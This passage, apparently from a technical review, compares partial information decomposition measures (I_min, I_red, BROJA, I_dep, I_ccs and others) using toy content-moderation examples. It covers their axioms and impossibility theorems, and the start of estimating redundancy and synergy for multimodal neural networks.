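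The measure that Williams and Beer proposed along with the framework, I_min, also takes a minimum, but separately for each outcome. They point out that two sources can provide the same amount of information on average while being informative about different outcomes. They therefore start from the specific information that a source provides about one outcome y:

I(Y=y; X) = Σ p(x|y) log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)]

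where the sum runs over the values of X. This is the average reduction in how surprising y is for someone who learns X. The redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' specific informations, averaged over the outcomes:

R = Σ p(y) min[I(Y=y; X1), I(Y=y; X2)]

Their worked example has three equally likely outcomes, and it fits a moderation system whose posts are harmless, show a weapon in the image or contain a threat in the text, but never both. If the post shows a weapon, the image raises the probability of that outcome from 1/3 to 1, which is 1.585 bits. The text contains no threat, so it rules out only one alternative and raises the probability to 1/2, which is 0.585 bits. For a threat, the figures are reversed. For a harmless post, each input rules out one alternative and provides 0.585 bits. The smaller figure is 0.585 for every outcome, so R = 0.585. Each input provides 0.918 bits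 in total, which leaves 0.333 bits of unique information for each and 0.333 bits of synergy. The minimum rule would give R = 0.918, no unique information and S = 0.667.

Going outcome by outcome doesn't help with the two-bit copy, though. Take the label "weapon only", which has a probability of 1/4. Seeing the weapon raises this to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, and so does seeing that the text has no threat. The other three labels work the same way, so R = 1 and S = 1, as under the minimum rule. The two inputs provide the same amount of information about each label, but they rule out different alternatives, and I_min doesn't account for this difference.

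Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, showed that this makes I_min insensitive to the correlation between the two copied bits. I_min stayed at 1 bit as they varied the bits from complete independence to complete agreement. In randomly generated distributions, I_min also tended to grow relative to their own measure as the number of possible target values rose, which is a reason for caution when applying it to a model with a large vocabulary of answers.

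### Comparing directions

Harder and colleagues' measure, I_red, depends on which outcomes a source makes more likely and which it makes less likely. Learning that X1 has the value x1 changes the probability of each outcome y from p(y) to p(y|x1). I_red counts this change as redundant to the extent that information from X2 could reproduce it.

To calculate this, they take the distributions p(y|x2) that result from learning each value of X2, along with all weighted mixtures of them. For each x1, they find the mixture that is closest to p(y|x1), using Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). If q(y|x1) is this closest mixture, the projected information of X1 onto X2 is:

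P(X1→X2) = Σ p(x1,y) log₂[q(y|x1)/p(y)]

The same calculation with the sources exchanged gives P(X2→X1), and the redundancy is the smaller of the two:

R = min[P(X1→X2), P(X2→X1)]

For the two-bit copy, the labels are, in order, "weapon and threat", "weapon only", "threat only" and "neither". Seeing a weapon gives them the probabilities (½, ½, 0, 0). Reading the text gives either (½, 0, ½, 0) or (0, ½, 0, ½). The mixture of these two closest to (½, ½, 0, 0) has equal weights and equals (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). These are also the probabilities before anyone looks at the post, so q(y|x1) equals p(y), every logarithm is zero, and the projected information is zero. R and S are therefore 0, and each source has 1 bit of unique information.

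When the copied bits are correlated, I_red equals the mutual information between them. Harder and colleagues argue that every redundancy measure should have this property, which they call identity. Some later researchers disagree.

For AND, I_red gives the same result as I_min. Learning that there is no weapon, or that there is no threat, makes it certain that the system will clear the post. Learning that there is a weapon, or that there is a threat, makes flagging and clearing equally likely. Because the two sources change the probabilities in the same ways, the closest mixture matches exactly, and all 0.311 bits count as redundant.

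The inputs to AND are independent, however, and *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* argued that independent inputs can't be redundant. Harder and colleagues reply that the absence of a weapon gives no information about the text, but the absence of either a weapon or a threat is enough to show that the system will clear the post. They call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from how the decider works, and call redundancy from correlated inputs source redundancy. Their reply is persuasive for explaining decisions, because there are two separate reasons to clear a post with neither feature, whether or not weapons and threats tend to occur together.

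### Comparing usefulness

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) propose the BROJA measure, named after its five authors' initials, in *Quantifying unique information*. It is based on the idea that if X1 has unique information about Y, there must be some situation in which a person does better by knowing X1 than by knowing X2. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a game in which Alice, who can see one variable, has to prove that it contains information the other lacks.

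A situation of this kind is a decision problem, which consists of a set of possible actions and a reward for each action that depends on the value of Y. A person who can't see Y looks at one source and takes the action with the highest expected reward. X1 has no unique information if, in every decision problem, looking at X2 gives an expected reward at least as high as looking at X1.

Nobody could check every decision problem, but a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell makes this unnecessary. X2 serves at least as well in all of them exactly when someone could imitate X1 by adding noise to X2. More precisely, there must be a set of probabilities λ(x1|x2) such that, for every x1 and y:

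p(x1,y) = Σ p(x2,y) λ(x1|x2)

where the sum runs over the values of X2. X1 is then a "garbling" of X2.

The person in the game sees only one source at a time, so the correlation between the sources can't affect the rewards. Whether a source has unique information therefore depends only on the joint distribution of X1 and Y and that of X2 and Y. Bertschinger and colleagues also assume that the amount of unique information depends only on these two distributions, which implies the same for R. Unlike the first claim, this assumption doesn't follow from their definition, so others can reject it.

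To turn the premise into numbers, they consider the set Δ of all joint distributions Q of X1, X2 and Y that keep both source-target pairs:

Q(x1,y) = p(x1,y) and Q(x2,y) = p(x2,y) for all values

The distributions in Δ differ only in how the two sources go together for a given value of Y. The four atoms are:

U1 = min I_Q(X1;Y|X2)

U2 = min I_Q(X2;Y|X1)

R = max [I_Q(X1;Y) + I_Q(X2;Y) − I_Q(X1,X2;Y)]

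S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min I_Q(X1,X2;Y)

Each minimum or maximum is over all Q in Δ, and the subscript means that Q replaces the real distribution in the calculation. Under the premise, R, U1 and U2 are the same for every Q in Δ, and only the synergy varies. Conditional mutual information is U1 + S, so it is smallest when synergy is smallest, and its minimum is exactly U1 if some Q has no synergy. BROJA in effect assumes that there is always such a Q, so the two pairs alone are never enough to prove that synergy exists. Bertschinger and colleagues show that one Q solves all four problems. Griffith and Koch arrived at an equivalent measure from a different starting point.

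In the real AND system, the four combinations of features are equally common. In the solution, Q, half the posts have neither feature and the system clears them, a quarter have both and it clears them, and a quarter have both and it flags them. The image still shows a weapon in half the posts, and the system still flags half of those, so the image-answer pair has the same distribution as in the real system. The same is true of the text-answer pair. But in Q the two inputs are always equal, so neither adds information about the answer once the other is known. U1 and U2 are therefore 0, which gives R = 0.311 and S = 0.5.

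For the two-bit copy, Δ contains only the real distribution. The label records both inputs, so once we fix how each input goes with the label, there is nothing left to vary. The formulas then need no optimisation:

U1 = I(X1;Y|X2) = 2 − 1 = 1

U2 = I(X2;Y|X1) = 2 − 1 = 1

R = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0

S = 2 − 2 = 0

(A table in the 2013 preprint lists 1 bit of synergy for this case, but this must be a slip, since the same paper proves that the synergy is zero.) If the two inputs are correlated, R is the mutual information between them, as it is for I_red.

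Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that any other measure that follows their premise, has no negative atoms and varies continuously with the probabilities gives at least as much redundancy and synergy as BROJA, and no more unique information. I_red is one such measure. It agrees with BROJA on most simple examples, but James and colleagues used a computer search to find a small distribution for which I_red gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and BROJA gives 0.333.

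Critics still say that BROJA overstates redundancy, and they object to its premise. In the AND calculation, the real inputs are independent, but in the solution Q they are copies of each other. James and colleagues note that this correlation can seem artificial, depending on what one takes the sources and target to represent.

In one of their examples, half of all posts have neither feature and the system clears them. In version A, every flagged post has exactly one feature, a weapon in half of them and a threat in the other half. In version B, half the flagged posts have both features and half have neither, so the two inputs are always identical. The image-answer and text-answer pairs are the same in both versions, so the premise forces BROJA to give both the same redundancy, R = 0.311, and no unique information.

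That is correct for version B, where the inputs are copies, but odd for version A, where each flagged post has a telltale feature in only one input. The decision-theoretic reading explains the result, because someone who had only the image or only the text would do equally well with either in both versions. A finding of no unique information under BROJA therefore means that the sources are interchangeable for such a person, not that they give the same information about each post.

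### The largest shared garbling

Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, keeps Blackwell's comparison but uses it to define redundancy directly. The model is set theory, where the intersection of two sets is the largest set that fits inside both. In place of "fits inside", Kolchinsky puts "is a garbling of":

R = max I(Q;Y), over all variables Q that are garblings of X1 and also of X2

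Q is a hypothetical source that could be produced by adding noise to X1 alone or by adding noise to X2 alone, and R is the most information about Y that such a source could provide. For AND, the image and the text are equally informative in every respect, so either can serve as Q, and R = 0.311. When Y is a copy of both inputs, Kolchinsky proves that R equals the Gács-Körner common information, which is the information that can be determined with certainty from either input alone. Two independent bits have no such information in common, so R = 0.

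Kolchinsky defines synergy separately, by analogy with the union of two sets, the smallest set that contains both:

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min I(Q;Y), over all Q of which X1 and X2 are both garblings

The minimum equals BROJA's minimum of I_Q(X1,X2;Y), so the synergy is the same as BROJA's. But because R and S have separate definitions, Kolchinsky's atoms need not add up to the joint information.

Suppose the moderation system again files posts under four labels, but weapons and threats now usually appear together, so that the two inputs agree in 90% of posts. The mutual information between the inputs is then 0.531 bits, and the label contains 1.469 bits. BROJA divides the label's information into 0.531 bits of redundancy and 0.469 bits of unique information for each source. Under Kolchinsky's definition, R is 0, because nothing about the text can be inferred from the image with certainty. Each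 source then has a full bit of unique information, and there is no synergy. These terms add up to 2 bits, so S would have to be −0.531 for the total to match the information in the label.

Kolchinsky accepts this and argues that the analogy with sets does not hold here. The measure also works for any number of sources, while I_red, BROJA and the next measure, I_dep, give a full decomposition only for two. But Kolchinsky's atoms are not shares of a whole, so a statement such as "30% of the information is redundant" loses its ordinary meaning.

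### Taking the inputs' correlation into account

James and colleagues' measure, I_dep, starts from unique information, like BROJA, but also takes account of how the sources are related. The three variables have three pairwise connections, X1 with Y, X2 with Y, and X1 with X2. For each selection of these connections, James and colleagues take the most random distribution that reproduces them, so that it has no other structure. They then add the connection between X1 and Y to each selection that lacks it, and record how much this increases the information that X1 and X2 jointly carry about Y. The unique information of X1 is the smallest of these increases.

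They prove that the smallest rise is always one of two quantities:

U1 = min[I_A(X1;Y|X2), I_B(X1;Y|X2)]

Distribution A is the most random distribution that keeps the two source-target connections, and B is the most random one that keeps all three.

AND is the only distribution with its three pairwise connections, so B gives the ordinary conditional mutual information of 0.5 bits. In A, the features are independent of each other among flagged posts and among cleared posts. A third of cleared posts have a weapon and a third have a threat, so a ninth of cleared posts have both. These make up a twelfth of all posts, while flagged posts with both features make up a quarter, so a post with both features has a 75% chance of being flagged.

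If the text has no threat, the answer is certain and the image adds nothing. Half the time the text has a threat, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. In a third of those cases the image shows no weapon, which settles the answer. In the other two thirds it shows one, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. The image therefore adds ½ × (1 − ⅔ × 0.811) = 0.230 bits on average. This is less than 0.5, so U1 = 0.230. By symmetry U2 is the same, and the equations give R = 0.082 and S = 0.270.

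I_ccs, which Ince introduced in 2017, also finds unique information in AND but gets there by looking at individual cases before averaging. The name stands for common change in surprisal. The surprisal of an outcome is log₂(1/p(y)), which is large if the outcome is unlikely. Learning x1 lowers it by:

i(x1;y) = log₂[p(y|x1)/p(y)]

This is positive if x1 makes the outcome more likely and negative if it makes the outcome less likely. The overlap between the sources in one case is the local version of co-information:

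c = i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y)

The redundancy is the average of c over all cases, but c counts only if it has the same sign as all three changes in surprisal. Otherwise the case contributes zero. As *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* sets out, Ince calculates all this with the most random distribution that keeps each source-target pair and the relation between the sources. For AND, this is again AND itself, and the four kinds of post are equally common:

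| Post | i(x1;y) | i(x2;y) | i(x1,x2;y) | c | Counts toward R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature, cleared | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | Yes |
| Weapon only, cleared | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 | No |
| Threat only, cleared | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | −0.585 | No |
| Both features, flagged | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Adds nothing |

The result is R = ¼ × 0.415 = 0.104 bits, all from posts with neither feature, which either input alone would have been enough to clear. The equations then give 0.208 bits of unique information for each source and 0.292 bits of synergy.

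Recent studies have used I_ccs on much larger systems. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* offers it as an alternative to the minimum rule for text and calculates the changes in surprisal from a language model's probabilities. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) applies an extension of it to large numbers of samples from Gaussian systems. Both studies count only the samples in which the changes in surprisal have the same sign.

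Finn and Lizier (2018) object in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* that redundancy and synergy can cancel out in the local co-information of a single case, just as they can in the average. For the flagged posts in the table, c is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which could mean that the inputs don't overlap or that overlap and synergy are equal. Ince's sign rule removes many of the unclear cases but not this one.

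I_ccs can also produce negative atoms. Suppose a model always takes its yes-or-no answer from the image, and the caption suggests the same answer 90% of the time. The caption alone provides 0.531 bits about the answer. When the two inputs agree, c is 0.848. When they disagree, the signs differ and the case contributes zero, so R = 0.9 × 0.848 = 0.763 bits. This is more than the caption's total information, so the caption's unique information is 0.531 − 0.763 = −0.232 bits. Kolchinsky reports that I_ccs typically gave redundancies above the mutual information between the inputs in examples of this type.

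The negative value comes from the 10% of cases where the caption is misleading. In those cases, the caption lowers the log probability of the actual answer by 2.32 bits, which averages to −0.232 bits over all cases. Defenders of I_ccs regard this as an accurate description of a source that sometimes misinforms. The negative value is also a good reason not to read I_ccs values as shares of a total. A method that doesn't allow negative atoms would give 0.531 bits of redundancy and no unique information for the caption, which would hide that the caption was sometimes wrong.

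### The results side by side

James and colleagues give all four atoms for AND under five of the measures. Kolchinsky reports matching redundancies, as do Harder and colleagues. The papers also give the results for the other three deciders, and the minimum-rule figures follow from that rule's formula. Each entry lists the redundancy, the unique information of each source (the same for both) and the synergy, in bits.

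| Measure | AND | Exclusive-or | Duplicate inputs | Two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| I_min | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| I_red | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| BROJA | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Kolchinsky | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| I_dep | 0.082, 0.230, 0.270 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
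| I_ccs | 0.104, 0.208, 0.292 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The measures' agreement in the exclusive-or and duplicate-input columns is weak evidence that any of them is sound, because the equations force those values on any measure without negative atoms. The two-bit copy counts against the minimum rule and I_min, because both assign it positive redundancy, and it is hard to see how two independent facts, each visible in only one input, are redundant.

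The right answer is less clear for AND. The first five measures give no unique information because the image and the text have the same statistical relationship to the answer. I_dep and I_ccs give each source about 0.2 bits of unique information because the inputs are independent and, in half of all posts, only one of them is a reason to clear the post.

The disagreement is sharper when the inputs take turns. Suppose a model has to say whether a post is about a cat or a dog. In half the posts, the picture shows the animal and the caption doesn't mention it. In the other half, the caption names the animal and the picture doesn't show it. Each input alone provides half a bit, and together they provide 1 bit. James and colleagues' figures for an example with this structure are:

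| Measure | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min, I_red and BROJA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I_dep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| I_ccs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

James and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what their own value of 0.25 means in practice. The other two rows are easier to interpret. Under BROJA, neither source has unique information, because someone who had to choose in advance between seeing only the pictures and seeing only the captions would do equally well either way. But in every post, one input identified the animal and the other didn't, and I_ccs is the only one of these measures that attributes all the information to the input that supplied it.

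## Does any measure meet all reasonable demands, and how much does the choice matter?

One way to choose among competing measures is to list the properties any sensible measure should have and check which measures have them. In a March 2026 review, Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about 20 such properties. None of the measures has every property, and several theorems show that no measure can have them all.

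### The demands

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, set out the three that Williams and Beer proposed for redundancy:

- Symmetry: the order of the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source includes everything in one of the others.

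Others have since added more:

- Non-negative atoms: no atom is below zero.
- Identity: if the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy is the mutual information between them. A weaker version requires only that independent sources have no redundancy about their own copy.
- Relabelling: renaming the target's values, for example from "weapon only" to "B", changes nothing.
- Additivity: if two unrelated tasks are treated as one, their redundancies add up.
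- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities changes the redundancy only slightly.

All 19 measures satisfy the symmetry, self-redundancy and relabelling properties. Additivity and continuity received little attention until recently, although mutual information has both. The two-bit copy shows why additivity matters. It combines two unrelated tasks, one in which only the image gives 1 bit and one in which only the text does. The minimum rule finds no redundancy in either task alone but 1 bit when they are combined. Continuity matters because researchers estimate probabilities from limited samples. Under Kolchinsky's measure, two identical bits have 1 bit of redundancy about their copy, but none if they differ once in a million cases.

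For the seven measures described earlier, the review's findings are:

| Measure | Monotonic | Non-negative, two sources | Non-negative, three or more | Weak identity | Full identity | Additive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| I_min | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| I_red | yes | yes | undefined | yes | yes | no | partly |
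| BROJA | yes | yes | undefined | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| I_dep | yes | yes | undefined | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kolchinsky | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| I_ccs | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Rauh and colleagues' counterexample shows why no measure in the table satisfies even the weak form of identity while keeping its atoms non-negative for three or more sources.

### Three bits in a two-bit space

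Suppose the picture and soundtrack of a video are each cheerful or gloomy, independently of each other. The subtitles show only whether the two match. Each of the three inputs is one bit, and the third is the exclusive-or of the first two. A system records all three, so the target is Y = (X1, X2, X3).

Any two of the inputs determine the third, so the record has only four possible values. All four are equally likely, which means the record contains 2 bits of information. Each input alone provides 1 bit.

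Picture and sound are independent, so by the identity property they have no redundancy about a record of just those two. They also determine the subtitles, so adding the subtitles to that record only relabels it, and picture and sound have no redundancy about the full record either. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, which are also independent. Each input therefore provides 1 bit with no overlap, but the full record contains only 2 bits in total, so some atom must be negative.

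Rauh and colleagues also show which atom must be negative. Each input's bit is also available from the other two combined, which gives three atoms of 1 bit each. Since the total is only 2 bits, the atom for information that any two inputs provide together, but no input provides alone, must be −1 bit or less.

The result needs fewer assumptions than the original proof used. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, show that the weak form of identity is enough, that monotonicity is unnecessary, and that the conflict occurs whenever there are three or more sources. They also point out that relabelling was an unstated assumption of the original proof. Any two of the three properties (non-negative atoms, identity and relabelling) can hold together, so a measure has to give up only one.

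Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find how many of the 20 properties a measure can have, depending on which one is given up. A measure that keeps Williams and Beer's three demands can have up to 18 without non-negative atoms for three or more sources, up to 17 without relabelling, and up to 16 without identity. These totals are a poor guide to which property to give up, because some properties matter much more than others for a given purpose. For two sources, up to 19 of the 20 can hold together. BROJA has 16, the most of any existing measure.

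### Breaking up the target, or holding an input fixed

The target chain rule for redundancy is the only property that must be given up even with two sources. Mutual information follows this rule, since the information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known. It would be convenient if redundancy followed it too.

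Suppose a system reports the mood of the picture and whether the sound matches it. An analyst who starts with the mood finds no redundancy, because the sound gives no information about it. Once the mood is known, the picture adds nothing about the match, so the total redundancy is 0. An analyst who starts with the match also finds no redundancy at first, but once the match is known, the picture and the sound each reveal the mood, which makes 1 bit of redundancy. The total therefore depends on the order. Matthias and colleagues used this example to prove that the target chain rule conflicts with non-negative atoms and relabelling, and Liardi and colleagues independently proved that the rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's three demands.

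A similar problem arises when one of the sources, such as the wording of a question, is already known. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, compares two ways to find what the other sources add. The first decomposes the information from all the sources and sets aside what the known source provides. The second fixes the known source at each of its values, decomposes the remaining information, and averages the results.

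Gutknecht's counterexample applies when a question's wording determines whether the picture or the sound contains a yes-or-no answer. With one wording, the picture gives the answer and the sound always indicates "no". With the other, the sound gives the answer and the picture always indicates "yes". For a fixed wording, only one of them is informative, so they have no redundancy. But across both wordings, the picture and the sound each provide 0.311 bits about the answer and together provide 0.5. The co-information is 0.123 bits, so any decomposition with non-negative atoms must include at least that much redundancy. I_min gives 0.5 bits by the first method and none by the second.

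Gutknecht proves that, with three or more sources, no measure with non-negative atoms makes the two methods always agree. Three existing measures, including Finn and Lizier's, do make them agree, but all three produce negative atoms. Two studies of the same model and data can therefore report different amounts of redundancy if one holds the question fixed and the other treats it as a source.

### Models that take image, sound and text

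Given these results, no measure is fully satisfactory for a model with three inputs. The minimum rule and I_min keep all 18 atoms non-negative but can count independent facts as redundant. Each of the other five measures in the table either allows negative atoms or is undefined beyond two sources.

One way around this is to merge inputs, for example by comparing the text with the image and sound combined. Rauh and colleagues point out that BROJA's atoms keep their meaning in such comparisons, and prove that a source's unique information never increases when an input is added to the other side, as one would hope. But merging hides interactions within a group. If the answer is the exclusive-or of image and sound, and the text is irrelevant, this comparison gives 1 bit of unique information to the image-sound pair and no synergy.

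Merging can also make opposite effects cancel. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives an example that could describe an image with two independent facts, a text that repeats the first, and a sound that provides a key to the second. The target consists of the first fact and the exclusive-or of the second fact with the key. Image and text have 1 bit of redundancy, and image and sound have 1 bit of synergy. When text and sound are merged and compared with the image, the co-information is 0, although every non-negative decomposition of this comparison contains at least 1 bit each of redundancy and synergy. Redundancy and synergy also commonly occurred together in the paper's random three-source systems. In 21% to 79% of them, depending on how they were generated, every non-negative decomposition had both in at least one comparison between a single source and one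 or both of the others.

The minimum rule is particularly unsuitable for merged inputs because it never gives the weaker source any unique information, and the single input is usually weaker than the merged group. Van Santen and colleagues cite a preprint on symptom networks that merged the other symptoms in this way and reported zero or nearly zero unique information for every link.

### Can independent inputs be redundant?

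The AND function, whose inputs are independent, is the test case for this dispute. Harder and colleagues classify its 0.311 bits of redundancy as mechanistic, which means the decider creates it, rather than as source redundancy, which is already present in correlated inputs.

They support this with two dice numbered 0 to 5, whose results a mechanism combines into α × (first die) + (second die). When α is 1, the output is the ordinary sum, and I_red is positive even if the dice are independent, because a high number on either die makes a high total more likely. For independent dice, the redundancy falls as α rises and reaches 0 when α is 6, because every pair of numbers then gives a different total and the output is just a relabelled copy of both dice. If the dice always show the same number, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits for every α, and all of it comes from the inputs. When the dice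 are partly correlated, redundancy comes from both the inputs and the mechanism, and Harder and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear how to separate the two.

A consistent two-source decomposition can also follow the opposing view, that independent inputs are never redundant. It sets R to the co-information when that is positive and to 0 otherwise. Independent inputs never have positive co-information, so their redundancy is always 0. The drawback is that AND with independent inputs then has no redundancy, even though either input alone was enough to clear a post with neither feature.

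Rauh and colleagues describe a strange consequence of accepting mechanistic redundancy, which is that inputs can have less redundancy about a whole output than about part of it. Under BROJA, the inputs to AND have 0.311 bits of redundancy about whether the system flags a post. If the system also reports which features it found, the redundancy drops to 0, because the output is now a copy of both inputs. Any measure with mechanistic redundancy, the weak identity property and no negative redundancy has this consequence. Defenders can reply that the two outputs are different prediction targets. Image and text are equally useful for predicting whether the system flags a post, but not for predicting which features it reports.

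The word "mechanistic" raises a further difficulty. Liardi and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to relabelling, so a measure that ignores labels can't tell them apart. If the four outcomes of the two-bit copy are called A, B, C and D, the names don't show that the output is a pair of separate facts. Finn and Lizier conclude that the identity property is a mistake and that even the two-bit copy can have redundancy, because learning either bit rules out the same amount of probability. Chicharro concludes instead that the composition of the target matters, and that the requirement that relabelling make no difference should be dropped. The dispute therefore concerns the same properties as Rauh and colleagues' counterexample, and no calculation can settle it.

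### For and against BROJA's premise

BROJA is based on the premise that unique information depends only on how each source relates to the target. Rauh and colleagues note that it is the only measure with non-negative atoms that satisfies both this premise and the condition that synergy can never be proved from those relationships alone. Anyone who rejects BROJA's results must therefore reject either the premise or the condition.

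In an example from Van Santen and colleagues, a picture and a caption each indicate the correct yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases, so each provides 0.531 bits of information about the answer. If both are always wrong in the same cases, the second input adds nothing. If their errors are independent, the two together provide 0.742 bits, because agreement between them makes the answer more certain.

Each input has the same relationship to the target in both situations, so BROJA gives 0.531 bits of redundancy and no unique information either way. When the mistakes are independent, it counts the additional 0.211 bits as synergy. For that same case, the decomposition based on positive co-information gives 0.320 bits of redundancy and 0.211 bits of unique information for each input.

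BROJA's answer is right for someone who has to choose one input, since either is equally good. But it classifies the benefit of a second opinion as synergy, the same category as exclusive-or, where neither input is useful alone. Liardi and colleagues report another objection, that BROJA's decision problems are too restrictive. Ince extended them to a wider class of games and found cases that violate the premise.

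### The range of possible answers

If an analyst insists on non-negative atoms, the three equations limit how far any two measures can disagree. With C for the co-information, the equations give every other atom in terms of R:

U1 = I(X1;Y) − R

U2 = I(X2;Y) − R

S = R − C

U1 and U2 can't be negative, so R can't exceed either source's mutual information with the target. S can't be negative, so R is at least C, and R itself is at least 0. Therefore:

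max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]

Van Santen and colleagues credit this range to Goodwell and Kumar. When R rises, each source's unique information falls by the same amount, and synergy rises by that amount. Each cell in the table gives two values in bits, the first for the lowest possible R and the second for the highest.

| Decider | R | Unique, each source | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |
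| Duplicate inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 to 0.311 | 0.311 to 0 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Inputs that take turns | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 90% accurate, independent mistakes | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0.211 to 0 | 0 to 0.211 |

The two limits coincide for exclusive-or and duplicate inputs, and more generally whenever one source alone gives no information about the target or adds nothing to the other. In all other cases, the choice of measure matters, and for AND it can change the synergy by a factor of more than two.

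Some conclusions are the same throughout the range. For example, the difference between the two unique atoms is always I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y). If the image alone is more informative than the text alone, the image's unique information is therefore at least this difference under every non-negative measure. Whether the text has any unique information can depend on the measure. AND has at least 0.189 bits of synergy under any non-negative measure.

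### From Hi-Fi to the minimum rule

In November 2026, Van Santen and colleagues showed that several measures always fall in the same order along this range. At the bottom is Hi-Fi, originally a method for scoring the importance of features. For two sources, its information-theoretic version is the decomposition based on positive co-information. The minimum rule (also called MMI) is at the top. In order of increasing redundancy, the measures are:

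Hi-Fi ≤ pairwise reference ≤ I_dep ≤ BROJA ≤ minimum rule

I_min and I_red always lie between BROJA and the minimum rule, inclusive. I_ccs allows negative atoms and can fall outside this range.

The measures follow this order because they have a common form. Each one sets R to the highest co-information in a set of distributions that share something with the real one, or to 0 if none is positive. Hi-Fi's set contains only the real distribution. The set for the pairwise reference, a new measure, contains every distribution in which each pair of variables has the same relationship as in the real one. I_dep's set also includes the distribution in which the sources are related only through the target. BROJA holds only the two source-target relationships fixed, and the minimum rule holds only the two amounts of mutual information fixed. Each set includes the one before it, so R can only stay the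 same or rise along the chain.

No fixed position in the range is right for every system. In the two-bit copy, where the inputs supply separate facts, the natural result is at the bottom of the range. Griffith and Koch's example of a shared letter and an exclusive-or digit has the same mutual informations, but its natural result is at the top, with 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Hi-Fi and the minimum rule each get one of these systems wrong, while the pairwise reference, I_dep and BROJA get both right.

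Van Santen and colleagues generated 800 random distributions to see how far apart the measures usually are, and placed each measure on a scale from 0 (Hi-Fi) to 1 (the minimum rule). BROJA's median position was 1.00 when the variables had two possible values and 0.63 when they had three. I_dep's median was between 0.13 and 0.23. BROJA yielded both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of the distributions, whereas Hi-Fi by definition never yields both.

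The choice of measure matters most for claims of synergy based on the minimum rule, which gives the largest synergy that any non-negative measure allows. Van Santen and colleagues simulated 600 systems in which two inputs affected the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome without interacting on that scale. The minimum rule gave a positive value for synergy in 86% of them. In 46%, the co-information was not negative, so another non-negative measure could have given zero.

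## How are the quantities estimated for neural networks, and how accurate are the estimates?

The toy deciders have known probabilities, so their atoms can be calculated directly once a measure is chosen. For a neural network, the probabilities have to be estimated from a sample of cases, which adds estimation error to the disagreement between measures. The sources are usually embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image or a text. Most estimators for multimodal models calculate the BROJA atoms.

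### Why counting fails

The obvious method, counting how often each combination of image, text and answer occurs, works only when there are few possible combinations. With two yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer there are eight, and a few hundred cases are plenty. But an embedding of 1,000 numbers, each recorded only as high or low, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰⁰) possible values, so no two different photographs in a dataset are likely to share one.

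Suppose 1,000 posts each have their own photograph and text, and a sarcasm detector flags the half in which the moods of the two disagree. This decision is an exclusive-or of the moods, so it has 1 bit of synergy and no redundant or unique information. In a table of counts, however, each photograph appears only once, next to one answer, so the photograph alone seems to supply 1 bit. The text alone and the pair also seem to supply 1 bit each. From these three values, the equations give 1 bit of redundancy and no synergy. More data doesn't help, because each new photograph has a new embedding and so also appears only once.

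An estimator therefore has to ignore some of the detail in the embeddings, and the atoms can depend on what it ignores.

### CVX: sort into groups, then optimise

Liang and colleagues proposed two estimators. The first, CVX, sorts each source's embeddings into a small number of groups and counts how often each pair of groups occurs with each answer. For image-and-question datasets, they used 20 groups per source, so the table of counts has 400 cells for each possible answer.

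CVX then searches BROJA's set Δ, the distributions that preserve each source's joint distribution with the answer, for the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the answer. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one. The method can handle about 100 groups per source and 100 answers. It is exact for the table it receives, so apart from numerical problems in the solver, all the error comes from making the table.

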